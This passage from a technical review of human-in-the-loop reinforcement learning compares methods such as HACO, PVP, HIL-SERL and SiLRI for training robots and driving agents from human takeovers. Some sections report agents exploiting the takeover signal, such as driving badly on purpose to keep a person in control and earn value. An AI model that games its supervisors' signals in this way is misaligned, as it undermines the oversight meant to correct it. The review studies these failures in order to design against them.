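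A much smaller bonus can cause the same problem because takeovers last many steps. With the paper's usual settings of $b = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a single critic would value a mistake followed by a successful 40-step takeover at about 1.49. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulated tests, performance with a single critic fell as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL's performance stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

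They argue that the bonus fades by itself because takeovers make up a shrinking share of the buffer as the robot improves. An exception is an action that only people ever took, which would keep its bonus in a table of values. But the optimistic critic can overrate any action by at most one bonus, so the remaining error should affect only choices between actions with similar values.

### Q-OIL on real robots

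The first robot tests used one arm and three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. One person supervised the training, which lasted up to 10,000 steps per task. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. However, each policy was tested only 10 or 20 times, and with only one supervisor, the tests can't show how the results vary between people.

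The other tests used two robot arms and a pretrained vision-language-action model. The researchers adapted the model to each task with 25 demonstrations, froze it and trained a small network to adjust the arms' movements. They compared Q-OIL with BC+RL, which is the same method without the bonus.

| Task and method | Full task completed (%) | Test attempts | Training steps under human control (%) |
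|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack pocket, Q-OIL | 50 | 30 | 18.1 |
| Put a bottle in a backpack pocket, BC+RL | 0 | 30 | 25.2 |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL | 70 | 10 | 10.7 |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube, BC+RL | 30 | 10 | 23.8 |

Both methods learned to pick up the bottle much more reliably than the original model did. They differed in stretching the pocket and inserting the bottle, where the bonus seems to have focused practice on the hardest part. The gap between 15 successes and none is too large to explain by luck in testing. The gap in coffee pouring, seven successes against three, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 in a two-sided exact test). Each method also appears to have been trained only once per task, so a lucky training run could have affected either comparison.

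### Why HIL-SERL can look both strong and weak

HIL-SERL succeeded in every test attempt in its own paper, yet Teegavarapu and colleagues report that it failed to learn within their limit on training steps. These results are compatible because HIL-SERL's memory-module policy trained on 32,000 steps, more than three times the usual limit of 10,000 in Q-OIL's single-arm tests. At ten steps a second, that limit allows about 17 minutes of movement. When Teegavarapu and colleagues gave the competing methods extra steps on one task, those methods began to succeed.

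HIL-SERL probably needs the additional time because its actor can't learn to favor a correction until the critic has learned that the correction leads to success. Q-OIL's bonus and cloning term steer the actor toward people's actions sooner. This matters most when robot time is short. The single-arm tests don't show whether Q-OIL would keep its lead over 32,000 steps.

The tasks and equipment also differ. Handling a shirt button takes different movements from handling a memory module, and using a method on another robot means choosing new cameras, controls and settings. The experiments in *ReF-HIL* (2026), for instance, used public HIL-SERL code that the researchers had adapted to their own robot arm.

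Results also vary with the operator, because HIL-SERL works best with short corrections and may become unstable with long ones. An operator who knows this can give the method better data than one who simply rescues the robot whenever it struggles. HIL-SERL's good results in the tests by Lin and colleagues depended on people controlling more than half of the training steps. The same algorithm could have done much worse with less help or a less practised operator.

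## Learning from takeovers without a reward

Most of the robots in the previous section earned a reward for completing the task. Success is harder to define for a car, because one that reaches its destination after forcing a cyclist off the road hasn't driven well. But a supervisor who takes the wheel shows that the agent's driving has become unacceptable and what it should do instead. RLIF used only the timing of takeovers, while the methods below also use the person's actions and can teach an agent to drive without any reward.

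### Copying the person's steps

HG-DAgger learns only by imitating the demonstrations and the steps taken under human control. *HG-DAgger* describes tests on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Every policy was first trained to imitate 10,000 human steps, and people then added as many as 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a real car steering around simulated obstacles, the policy trained by behaviour cloning left the road six times in about a kilometre and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, while HG-DAgger's did neither. The drives were too short to show whether HG-DAgger's policy was better than DAgger's, but HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

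The takeovers also provided a limit for safe driving. The policy was an ensemble of networks, and the program recorded how much their outputs differed whenever a person took over. The limit was the average of the last quarter of these records. In simulation, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above this limit as from states below it. A car could therefore use the limit to decide when to hand over to a more cautious controller.

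HG-DAgger discards everything the agent did by itself. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that this can change the policy's behaviour a lot from one round to the next, so that it makes new mistakes where nobody has corrected it. Their method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), also copies the agent's steps, but gives the human steps more weight by drawing half of each batch from them, as RLPD does with demonstrations.

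They tested IWR on a simulated robot arm. One task was to thread a rod through a ring, and the other was to put a pod into a coffee machine and close the lid. The table shows success rates in per cent. Apart from the starting policy, all methods used about the same number of human steps.

| Method | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0 | 52.0 |
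| More full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| IWR with uniform sampling | 74.7 | – |
| IWR | 87.3 | 87.5 |

These figures are for the best saved version of each policy, so they overstate how well all the methods perform. The comparison between HG-DAgger and IWR is still convincing, because Mandlekar and colleagues also trained IWR on the coffee-machine data collected with HG-DAgger. IWR reached 85.6 per cent, so its lead comes mainly from how it uses the data.

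IWR copies the agent's steps without checking whether they were good. If the car drifts towards a barrier for a second before the person reacts, the agent is trained to imitate that drifting. Neither method uses the action that the person overruled or learns that a harmless-looking action can make a takeover necessary later.

### Cloning takeovers while the car drives

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, applied cloning from takeovers to driving agents built on large pretrained models. They trained a small network to output a human-like action and the probability $P$ that a person would take over. The car blends this action with the base agent's, weighting the human-like action by $P$. This avoids sudden handovers, but it brings back the danger that averaging two actions that pass an obstacle on opposite sides will steer the car into it.

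The program treats the network's weights as a probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule as new takeovers arrive. This should make the updates more stable than training afresh on each batch.

In the CARLA simulator, the added network raised the driving score of an agent called LMDrive from 27.0 to 35.6 on long routes and from 50.4 to 64.0 on short ones. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a score for obeying the rules. On the long routes, the rule score fell from 0.72 to 0.65, so the improvement there came from completing more of each route.

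A small amount of takeover data didn't help. With at most 1,500 frames of human control, the driving score on long routes was 26.5, slightly below LMDrive's own score. Shi and colleagues suggest that with so little data the network predicts $P$ badly and interferes at the wrong moments. Training on a fixed dataset, without rounds of new takeovers, gave a much lower score of 12.7.

### HACO: a value for good actions and a cost for takeovers

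A critic can estimate the later consequences of an action, which imitation leaves out. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained one without a reward in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. At every step of a takeover, their method, HACO, stores the action the person took and the one the agent would have taken. The critic learns to give the person's action a higher value than the agent's. Temporal-difference updates without a reward term spread these values to earlier steps. HACO also encourages the agent to vary its actions as long as the person doesn't object.

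When Li and colleagues trained a driving agent using only values learned from a person's takeovers, it headed straight for the edge of the road. High values had spread back from the person's actions to the states before them, and the agent could reach those states by driving badly enough to make the person take over. In tests without a supervisor, it never reached its destination.

HACO therefore has a second critic that estimates the future cost of takeovers, and the actor looks for actions with a high value and a low cost. The cost of a takeover depends on how far the two actions point in different directions:

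$$C = 1 - \cos\big(a^{\text{agent}}, a^{\text{human}}\big)$$

Each action can be drawn as an arrow with one component for steering and one for the pedals. If the agent accelerates straight ahead and the person brakes, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If the person also accelerates, but steers left as strongly as they accelerate, the angle between the arrows is 45 degrees and the cost is 0.29. Only the first step of a takeover has a cost, because the agent's action at that step provoked the takeover.

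A fixed penalty of 1 per takeover would be simpler, but an agent trained with it never moved from its starting point. People react late, so the agent may already be correcting its mistake when the person takes the wheel. A fixed penalty punishes that correction, whereas the cosine-based penalty is close to zero if the person makes the same correction. The cosine ignores the strength of an action, though. An agent that brakes gently when the person brakes hard receives no penalty, even if gentle braking would have caused a crash.

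Agents reached their destination in 83 per cent of tests when people intervened often and briefly, but in 40 per cent when people intervened rarely and drove for longer each time. The 40 per cent figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is consistent with the advice for HIL-SERL to keep corrections short.

### PVP: labels that act as values

*Proxy Value Propagation* (PVP) is a simpler method from the same group. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, assign values directly. At every step of a takeover, the person's action should have a value of +1 and the overruled action a value of −1. The critic's first loss measures how far it is from these labels:

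$$L_{\text{label}} = \big[Q(s,a^{\text{human}}) - 1\big]^2 + \big[Q(s,a^{\text{agent}}) + 1\big]^2$$

The second loss is the usual temporal-difference error without a reward, and it applies to all steps, whoever was driving:

$$L_{\text{TD}} = \big[Q(s,a) - \gamma\,Q(s',a')\big]^2$$

The actor learns from the critic in the usual way, so PVP can adapt a standard method such as TD3 to learn from takeovers with few code changes.

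Suppose a car is drifting towards a barrier. The agent would go straight on, but the person steers left, so steering left gets +1 and going straight gets −1. The ten steps before the takeover have no labels, so their values depend on what the actor would do at the barrier. If it has learned to steer left there, the value is 0.99 one step before the takeover, 0.98 two steps before and 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 ten steps before. If it would still go straight, the value ten steps before is −0.90, so the agent favours the earlier states only once it can handle the barrier.

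### Why the labels can't be rewards

Giving the agent a reward of +1 for each step under human control is not an equivalent method, and it fails because it rewards bad driving. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that drives so badly that the person never gives back control would collect a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while an agent that drives perfectly by itself would collect nothing. In a preliminary experiment by Peng and colleagues, the policy learned nothing useful, however much people helped, because it misbehaved to keep the person in control. The single critic with a bonus in the previous section had the same flaw.

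A reward of −1 for the overruled action can't fix this. A temporal-difference update requires the state that an action leads to, and the car never carried out the overruled action. Trying it afterwards would mean driving into the barrier. A value label requires no next state, so PVP can mark the action as bad without anyone observing its outcome. The +1 is attached to steering left in that state, not to having a person at the wheel, so the agent has to steer left itself to obtain it.

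### Sampling both buffers equally

Like IWR, PVP draws half of each batch from the human steps. This matters more as the agent improves and takeovers become rarer. Peng and colleagues give the example of driving off at the start of an attempt, which takes only a moment and so leaves few recorded steps. Agents trained with uniform sampling sometimes failed to learn it even after several demonstrations.

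In CARLA, they removed or changed one part of PVP at a time:

| Version | Human steps | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6,600 | 73 |
| With the simulator's reward added | 4,400 | 47 |
| Without equal sampling | 2,800 | 33 |
| Without the agent's own steps | 4,200 | 33 |
| With values of unlimited size, similar to HACO's | 8,000 | 27 |
| With a randomly varying policy | 12,300 | 20 |

The success rates match whole numbers of successes in 15 test drives. If there were 15, the full method's lead of four drives over the version with a reward could easily be due to chance, but its lead of eight over the random policy is harder to explain that way. Three of the weaker versions also received much less human driving than the full method, which may partly explain their lower success rates. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, removing the temporal-difference loss lowered the success rate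 from 86 to 22 per cent, so spreading the labels to other states matters.

The poor result for the random policy is surprising, since exploration normally requires some randomness. Participants said the car kept swerving and they struggled to respond when it suddenly turned towards the roadside. They had to control nearly twice as many steps as with the full method, yet the resulting agent drove worse. The random version also used a different learning algorithm, so randomness may not be the only cause. When the researchers removed the randomness from HACO, its success rate fell from 40 to 20 per cent.

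PVP also worked with different controls and tasks. In the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, a person using a keyboard took 16 minutes to teach an agent to drive, controlling it for 1,200 of 20,000 steps.

### What it was like to train the agents

Five students aged between 20 and 30 trained agents with four methods and then rated each method. All had a driving licence and experience of video games. Each had first practised until they had succeeded at least ten times, and the order of the methods was random. *Compliance* is how well the agent did what the person intended, and *performance* is how well it learned and solved the task. The stress score is reversed, so 5 means the most relaxed.

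| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress (5 = relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

HACO was the most stressful method. This fits the complaints about random policies, since its agent varies its actions at random. PVP scored better than IWR on stress, but the difference is too small to be meaningful with five participants. PVP's lead in performance is larger, and participants could see it because they had to keep re-teaching IWR's agent what it had forgotten.

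### Extending a takeover into the future

Under PVP, a takeover labels only the states in which the person was driving. An agent heading for a parked lorry will probably make the same mistake a few metres further on, but the person has already steered away, so those more dangerous states never enter the data. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with predicted states.

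Once a second, their program predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if the agent repeats its current action, and shows this path to the supervisor as a row of dots. If the dots run into the lorry, the person takes over before the car gets close. The program then treats the person's action as better than the agent's in the first $L$ predicted states as well. With $L = 4$, one correction adds comparisons for four states that the car never reached.

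The policy learns from these comparisons directly, without a reward model or a critic. For each predicted state $\tilde{s}$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a^{\text{human}}|\tilde{s}) - \beta \log \pi(a^{\text{agent}}|\tilde{s})\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the log-probabilities of the two actions in place of the clips' rewards. If the policy gives the agent's action a probability of 0.8 and the person's 0.2, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.76. It falls to 0.63 when the two probabilities are reversed. A cloning loss on the steps that people really drove keeps the policy close to their behaviour.

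A longer horizon $L$ covers more of the states the agent would reach by itself, but the person's action suits the later ones less well. Steering gently left is right 20 metres before the lorry, but two metres before it only braking might help. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy can fall short of the person. One term in the bound shrinks as $L$ grows, and another increases. In their driving tests, success peaked at $L = 4$, or 0.4 seconds.

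With human supervisors in MetaDrive, the method reached 76 per cent success after 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes. People controlled 2,900 of these steps. PVP reached 46 per cent in the same number of steps, with 4,900 under human control.

In tests with a trained program standing in for the person, the full method succeeded in 81 per cent of drives, cloning alone in 42 per cent and the comparisons alone in 4 per cent. Copying the stand-in's action in the predicted states, without marking the agent's as worse, succeeded in only 36 per cent. This makes sense if the copied action is often not quite right in those states but still better than the agent's.

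The predictions came from running the simulator ahead, which a real car can't do. A simple formula for the car's own motion, which treated all other traffic as stationary, did almost as well, at 78 per cent. All the tests took place in simulation, though, and that assumption may work less well in real traffic.

### Bringing the reward back: C-HAC

An agent that learns only from takeovers also picks up its supervisors' caution. Li and colleagues noticed that HACO's agents drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down. A reward could teach such an agent to overtake, but adding one to PVP did not help in CARLA. One likely reason is that labels between −1 and 1 are on a different scale from a simulator's rewards.

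*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates learning from human guidance from learning from a reward. Its method, C-HAC, starts with a version of PVP whose critic outputs an average value and a measure of uncertainty. Meanwhile, a second critic uses the simulator's reward to learn how well the human-guided policy drives. In the next stage, which involves no people, the program trains a copy of the human-guided policy on the reward and keeps the original as a fallback.

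A learned gate chooses between the two policies at every step. From the second critic's averages $Q$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, it calculates the probability that the reward-trained policy's action is better:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{Q_{\text{reward}} - Q_{\text{guided}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{reward}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{guided}}^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The reward-trained policy gets control only if $P$ is above 0.85. Suppose the guided policy's action has an average value of 10, the reward-trained policy's action has an average of 12, and both standard deviations are 2. Then $P$ is 0.76, and the guided policy keeps control even though its action has a lower estimated value. If the average for the reward-trained policy's action is 13 instead, $P$ rises to 0.86 and that policy takes over.

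In MetaDrive, the first stage took 50,000 steps, with people in control for 15,000 of them, and the agent reached 83 per cent success. Another 950,000 steps without people raised this to 91 per cent and cut collisions per attempt from 0.31 to 0.16. The same type of algorithm trained on the reward alone for a million steps reached 77 per cent. In one congested scene, the guided policy slowed down and waited, while the final agent accelerated into a gap and overtook.

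The gate matters most just after people leave. Training directly on the reward then cut performance by 70 per cent. Choosing whichever policy had the higher average value limited the drop to 50 per cent, and requiring 85 per cent confidence limited it to 20 per cent. The second stage still caused about 140 collisions in training, compared with about 36 in the first, so it is not safe to run unsupervised on a real road.

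The researchers also trained a small driverless vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University for 100,000 steps, with an operator ready to take over throughout. The vehicle completed the training route and, on a second route, handled an obstacle, a stationary vehicle and a busy junction. The researchers report no success rate for these drives, so the test shows that the method can run on a real vehicle but not how reliable it is.

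### What the supervisor has to be able to do

As with any takeover, the supervisor has to be able to do the task and react in time. These methods also depend heavily on how well the person acts. PVP gives every human action the full +1, so a panicked swerve counts as much as a skilful one. Hug-DRL could ignore the panicked swerve because its critic also learned from a reward, but a critic that learns only from the person has no independent measure of how good an action is. Predictive Preference Learning may make the problem worse by applying a poor correction to several future states.

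Inattention is probably the most serious problem, because the agent's data look the same whether the person approved of its driving or was looking at their phone. Peng and colleagues give a bound that makes the effect visible. Let $\kappa$ be the probability that the agent does something undesirable and the person fails to step in, $\epsilon$ the probability that the person's own action is undesirable, and $\psi$ the share of steps under human control. The expected number of undesirable actions in a training attempt, with later ones discounted, is then at most

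$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\,\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\kappa = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\psi = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 1.6. Doubling the person's error rate raises it to 2.2, and doubling the rate of missed takeovers raises it to 2.6. As the agent improves and $\psi$ shrinks, the limit depends less on the person's driving skill but just as much on their attention. Peng and colleagues limited each experiment to an hour and gave people at least three hours' rest afterwards.

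## Allowing for late, mistaken and inconsistent input

People react late, choose poor actions and steer in ways that are hard to interpret, and each error needs its own remedy. Q-OIL's design is based on a study of such errors, in which Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded what people do when they supervise a robot.

### What supervisors do

Eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks with HIL-SERL. They used a SpaceMouse to take over. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

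To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value estimates. Because only success was rewarded, each value corresponds to a number of steps from success. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0.82 means success is about 20 steps away, and 0.67 means about 40.

Just before a takeover, the agent's actions were about as good by this measure as at other times. What differed was progress, because the value had stalled or fallen over the preceding steps. The researchers then compared three rules for predicting takeovers in data they had held back:

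| Rule | Predictions that were right (%) | Takeovers predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| The agent's latest action is poor | 11.4 | 44.9 |
| Recent progress is too low | 17.5 | 60.6 |

The progress rule did best, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. Its fitted threshold required the value to fall by 0.158 within nine steps, which is like going from 20 steps away to 41, for instance by dropping the object. The rule therefore detects setbacks better than it detects an arm that is merely stuck. Participants took over when they thought the arm was failing or progressing too slowly. If the researchers told them to do this, the finding partly reflects the instructions.

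The corrections were unreliable. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher reference value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the arm ended up further from success than it had been when the person took control.

These figures depend on the reference values, and one result suggests that those values have large errors. The researchers estimated that success took 3.16 times as many steps after a person's corrective action as after the best action. But a single wrong movement usually adds about two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so from 20 steps away the ratio should be about 1.1. The reference critic probably underestimates the value of human actions that differ from those in its training data.

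People may also have been following a different plan from the agent's. In the states where they made corrections, the agent's final policy preferred other actions, which had higher reference values. Since people and the final policy both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the two often had different plans, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. This is plausible, but the values can't confirm it, because a critic trained on grasps from the right may give a good grasp from the left a low value.

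### Late ratings

In an experiment with a robot controller, *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) found that people took about 20 steps, or 660 milliseconds, to respond. A program that applies each rating to the step at which it arrives will therefore often rate the wrong action. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) points out that this is a particular problem for agents that act frequently. According to *DQN-TAMER* (2018), ignoring the delay can make human feedback harmful.

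The simplest remedy is to shift every rating back by a fixed time, as GUIDE does. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also describe pausing the agent at every step until the person has answered. This removes the uncertainty, but at one second per answer, 20,000 steps take 5.6 hours, compared with 33 minutes at ten steps a second. Pausing is also impossible with a moving car.

A third option, which Deep TAMER uses, is to spread each rating over several past steps. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that the best distribution of delays is unknown, and that researchers often treat all delays within the usual range of reaction times as equally likely. If a car acts ten times a second and people take 0.3 to 0.8 seconds to respond, each of six steps gets a sixth of the rating. Harmless steps then receive part of the penalty for a bad one, so the agent needs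 more ratings to tell them apart. However, the agent in *DQN-TAMER* learned successfully even when the assumed distribution of delays was wrong.

### Late takeovers

Shifting the data can't repair a late takeover, because the supervisor never made the earlier correction. If a person grabs the controls just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) give this example in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. They also measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the supervisor, by training HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with short, medium and long delays. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. Attempts ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

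Their remedy is called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI). The supervisor states how far things had gone before each takeover:

1. The agent had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to crash.
4. It had already crashed, or the person was too late to prevent it.

LfDI uses these levels to compare stretches of driving. Suppose the supervisor took over at level 3 in one stretch, and didn't take over in another but would have done so at level 2. The first stretch must contain more error, so the program labels it as worse. If the supervisor took over at level 1 in the first stretch and would have waited until level 3 in the second, either stretch could be worse, so the program doesn't compare them.

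A network learns a cost for each action from these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. The policy learns to copy people where they drove and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else, including the moments before a late takeover. The cost network also needs training examples made by adding random noise to human actions, with the size of the noise as the cost. Without these examples, 99 per cent of motorway drives ended early.

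People supervised the agent in a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. A drive ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | Ended early, HG-DAgger (%) | Ended early, LfDI (%) | Performance, HG-DAgger | Performance, LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 85 | 34 | 510 units driven | 928 units driven |
| Roundabout | 36 | 24 | 61% completed | 72% completed |
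| Left turn | 45 | 40 | 52% completed | 51% completed |

The large gain on the motorway has several sources. LfDI also learned from unsupervised drives, in which the program automatically rated crashes as level 4. Without this extra data, 50 per cent of drives ended early. The researchers also asked supervisors to wait longer as the agent improved, so some of the delay was deliberate. The benefit might be smaller with supervisors who are trying to be prompt.

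Labelling the more than 2,200 motorway takeovers would also take about three hours, at five seconds each. When people's own labels were replaced with the level they had been asked to wait for, the share of early endings rose from 34 to 58 per cent. The LfDI car was also about 5 per cent slower than the HG-DAgger car.

### Mistaken corrections

A correction that arrives on time can still be wrong. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) treated inconsistent actions as a sign of where people are unreliable. They fitted a bell curve to people's actions in 20 demonstrations of a robot arm hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. The actions were similar when people picked up the knot but varied widely in states that required precision.

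Their method, SiLRI, therefore sets a different limit in each state on how far the policy may depart from human behaviour:

$$\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s) \rVert \le \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)$$

Here $\beta(s)$ is the average human action, $\sigma_\beta(s)$ is how much human actions vary, and $\kappa$ sets how strict the limit is. A network estimates both $\beta(s)$ and $\sigma_\beta(s)$ from demonstrations and takeovers, so the limit also applies in states that no person has visited. With $\kappa = 2$, for example, the policy would have to stay within 2 millimetres of the average movement where people vary by 1 millimetre, and within 10 millimetres where they vary by 5.

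The actor's loss enforces the limit through a weight $\lambda(s)$, which a separate network learns for each state:

$$L = \frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s) \rVert^2\Big]$$

If the policy goes beyond the limit, $\lambda(s)$ rises and pulls the policy back towards human behaviour. Within the limit, $\lambda(s)$ shrinks and the critic has more influence. The average weight rose above 1 early in training and later settled at around 0.3, which gives imitation 23 per cent of the total weight.

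Hug-DRL calculates its imitation weight from the critic's estimates, which are poor at first. SiLRI's limit doesn't depend on the critic, so it can use good corrections from the start. But the limit reflects how consistent people's corrections are, not how good they are. SiLRI will therefore hold the policy close to a mistake that someone makes every time, and will treat people as uncertain if they use two equally good grasps.

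Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with real robot arms. The table shows success rates in per cent for four of them, from 15 attempts each. In the disturbed tests, someone moved the object during the attempt.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | HG-DAgger, disturbed | HIL-SERL, disturbed | SiLRI, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93 | 93 | 100 | 7 | 33 | 93 |
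| Push a T-shaped block | 53 | 27 | 67 | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| Hang a Chinese knot | 53 | 0 | 100 | 27 | 0 | 53 |
| Pick up a spoon | 87 | 47 | 87 | 27 | 27 | 80 |

SiLRI reached 90 per cent success in at most half the time HIL-SERL took, saving 18 minutes. The bin task provides the best evidence for varying the weight. With the weight fixed at 0.5, the robot learned as quickly at first, but its success rate fell as it received more poor corrections.

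The researchers also compared a skilled operator with one who often made mistakes. On the block task, the skilled operator needed 99 steps per successful attempt and the other needed 125. SiLRI's success rate averaged about 74 per cent across the two operators, while HG-DAgger's averaged 63 per cent and varied more between them. Two operators are too few to establish whether skill matters, and the Hug-DRL experiments also left that question open.

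SiLRI needs 20 demonstrations and 40 to 65 minutes of supervised training per task. The operator also has to correct the network that detects success and follow rules about when to intervene. The operator completes the first three to five attempts for the robot. After that, the operator lets the robot continue after a serious error until time runs out, and steps in early only if the error happens again in the same place. A critic trained on reward needs data on where the robot's own mistakes lead, whereas HG-DAgger learns only from what people do, so this rule does not necessarily conflict with the finding that late takeovers teach less.

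### Personal habits

Some people's errors are regular enough to predict. For example, people who label an agent's driving for DAgger can easily turn the wheel too far or too late. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) had 34 people label recorded drives in a simulator. A path planner provided the ideal steering for each drive. Comparing each person's steering curve with the ideal one showed whether the person steered too much or too little, and too early or too late.

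Their method, MIND MELD, learns to correct these habits. Its network takes as input a person's steering shortly before and after each moment and a short list of numbers describing the person's style, and predicts the difference between the person's label and the ideal one. If someone who habitually oversteers gives a label of 30 degrees left and the network predicts that this is 8 degrees too much, DAgger receives 22 degrees left instead.

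In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 76 people and tested it on another 42. For each new person, the program left the network unchanged and fitted the style numbers using that person's labels for a set of recorded drives. This brought the new participants' labels 37.6 per cent closer to the ideal, which would be impossible if their errors were purely random.

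Each of the 42 people then taught a car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. With MIND MELD, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with plain DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with behaviour cloning. The later a person's labels tended to be, the more MIND MELD helped, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.36). The researchers didn't compare MIND MELD with HG-DAgger, which avoids the labelling problem by letting people drive, but they argue that the two could be combined.

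The main drawback is calibration, which requires every new person to label 16 recorded drives, four of them for practice, and someone to know the ideal steering for the rest. That is feasible for driving to a ball, but harder for the many tasks that have several good solutions. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) reduces this work with a network that estimates a person's style during teaching without ideal labels. The robot also tells people how their demonstrations go wrong. This feedback improved both the demonstrations and the robot's performance on new tasks, though the evidence for the second effect is weaker (p = 0.045).

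MIND MELD assumes that a person's habits stay the same. This assumption is risky for ratings because, as Zhang and colleagues note in the GUIDE paper, people's standards often change during training. Pref-GUIDE's five-second windows are therefore safer for ratings than a fixed correction for each person.

### Unclear intentions

Even a deliberate takeover may not show what the person wants. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver whose car was slowing down for two lower speed limits in a row. The driver pressed the accelerator four times and later explained that they would have preferred to slow down later and more smoothly. Copying the four bursts of acceleration would have made the ride jerky.

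The researchers, most of them at the carmaker Porsche, adapted a cruise control that plans its speed from a map. It uses a fixed rule instead of reinforcement learning, but the problem of interpreting takeovers is the same. To allow for slow reactions, the program extends each use of the pedals backwards by half its length, up to three seconds. A press of the accelerator between 400 and 460 metres along the road counts from 370 metres. To allow for exaggeration, the program averages the driver's speed with the planned speed and smooths the result. If the plan was 80 km/h and the driver went up to 100, the next plan is about 90. If the driver goes up to 100 again, the plan becomes 95.

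Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5-kilometre route in a simulator, first with the standard system and then with the adaptive one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and 40 of the 43 preferred the adaptive system's choice of speeds. The share of driving time in which drivers made adjustments fell from 54.7 to 23.0 per cent. These adjustments include changes to the set speed, which only the adaptive system remembered. Pedal use alone fell from 22.3 to 12.0 per cent.

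Everyone drove the adaptive system last, so familiarity with the route may have contributed to these results. The study also did not include a version that copied drivers' speeds directly, so it shows that drivers liked a system that learned from them, but not that the allowances for delay and exaggeration helped.

The system also learned from accidental inputs, and drivers found it irritating to undo what it had learned. Some felt unsure because the car could drive faster or slower than the speed on the display with no explanation. Schwager and colleagues propose sorting takeovers by their likely cause and learning only from those that a driver repeats in the same place over several drives. This would filter out many accidental inputs, but drivers would have to correct the car more often before it adapted.

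## Testing the trained agent against baselines

Once training ends, the agent has to do the task without its supervisor, so researchers should test it that way. Its success rate means little by itself. On an easy road, a cloned policy might do just as well, and so might an agent that learned from reward alone, without using any human time. A useful test needs roads the agent has not seen, several measures, and baselines trained and tested under the same conditions.

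### Simulators and unseen roads

MetaDrive is a lightweight driving simulator that assembles its maps at random from pieces of road such as roundabouts, ramps and junctions, so it can keep generating new ones. The experiments with HACO, PVP, C-HAC and Predictive Preference Learning all used its safety benchmark, which adds traffic, cones and warning triangles. The agent receives its speed, heading and steering, the way to the destination, and 240 measured distances to nearby vehicles and obstacles. It chooses a steering angle and a pedal setting ten times a second.

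MetaDrive gives the agent exact distances, so a good score there is weak evidence about driving from camera images. CARLA has fixed towns and can supply images. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the agent saw the street from above in an 84 by 84 pixel image. Sygkounas and colleagues used AirSim, a realistic simulator, for iDDQN.

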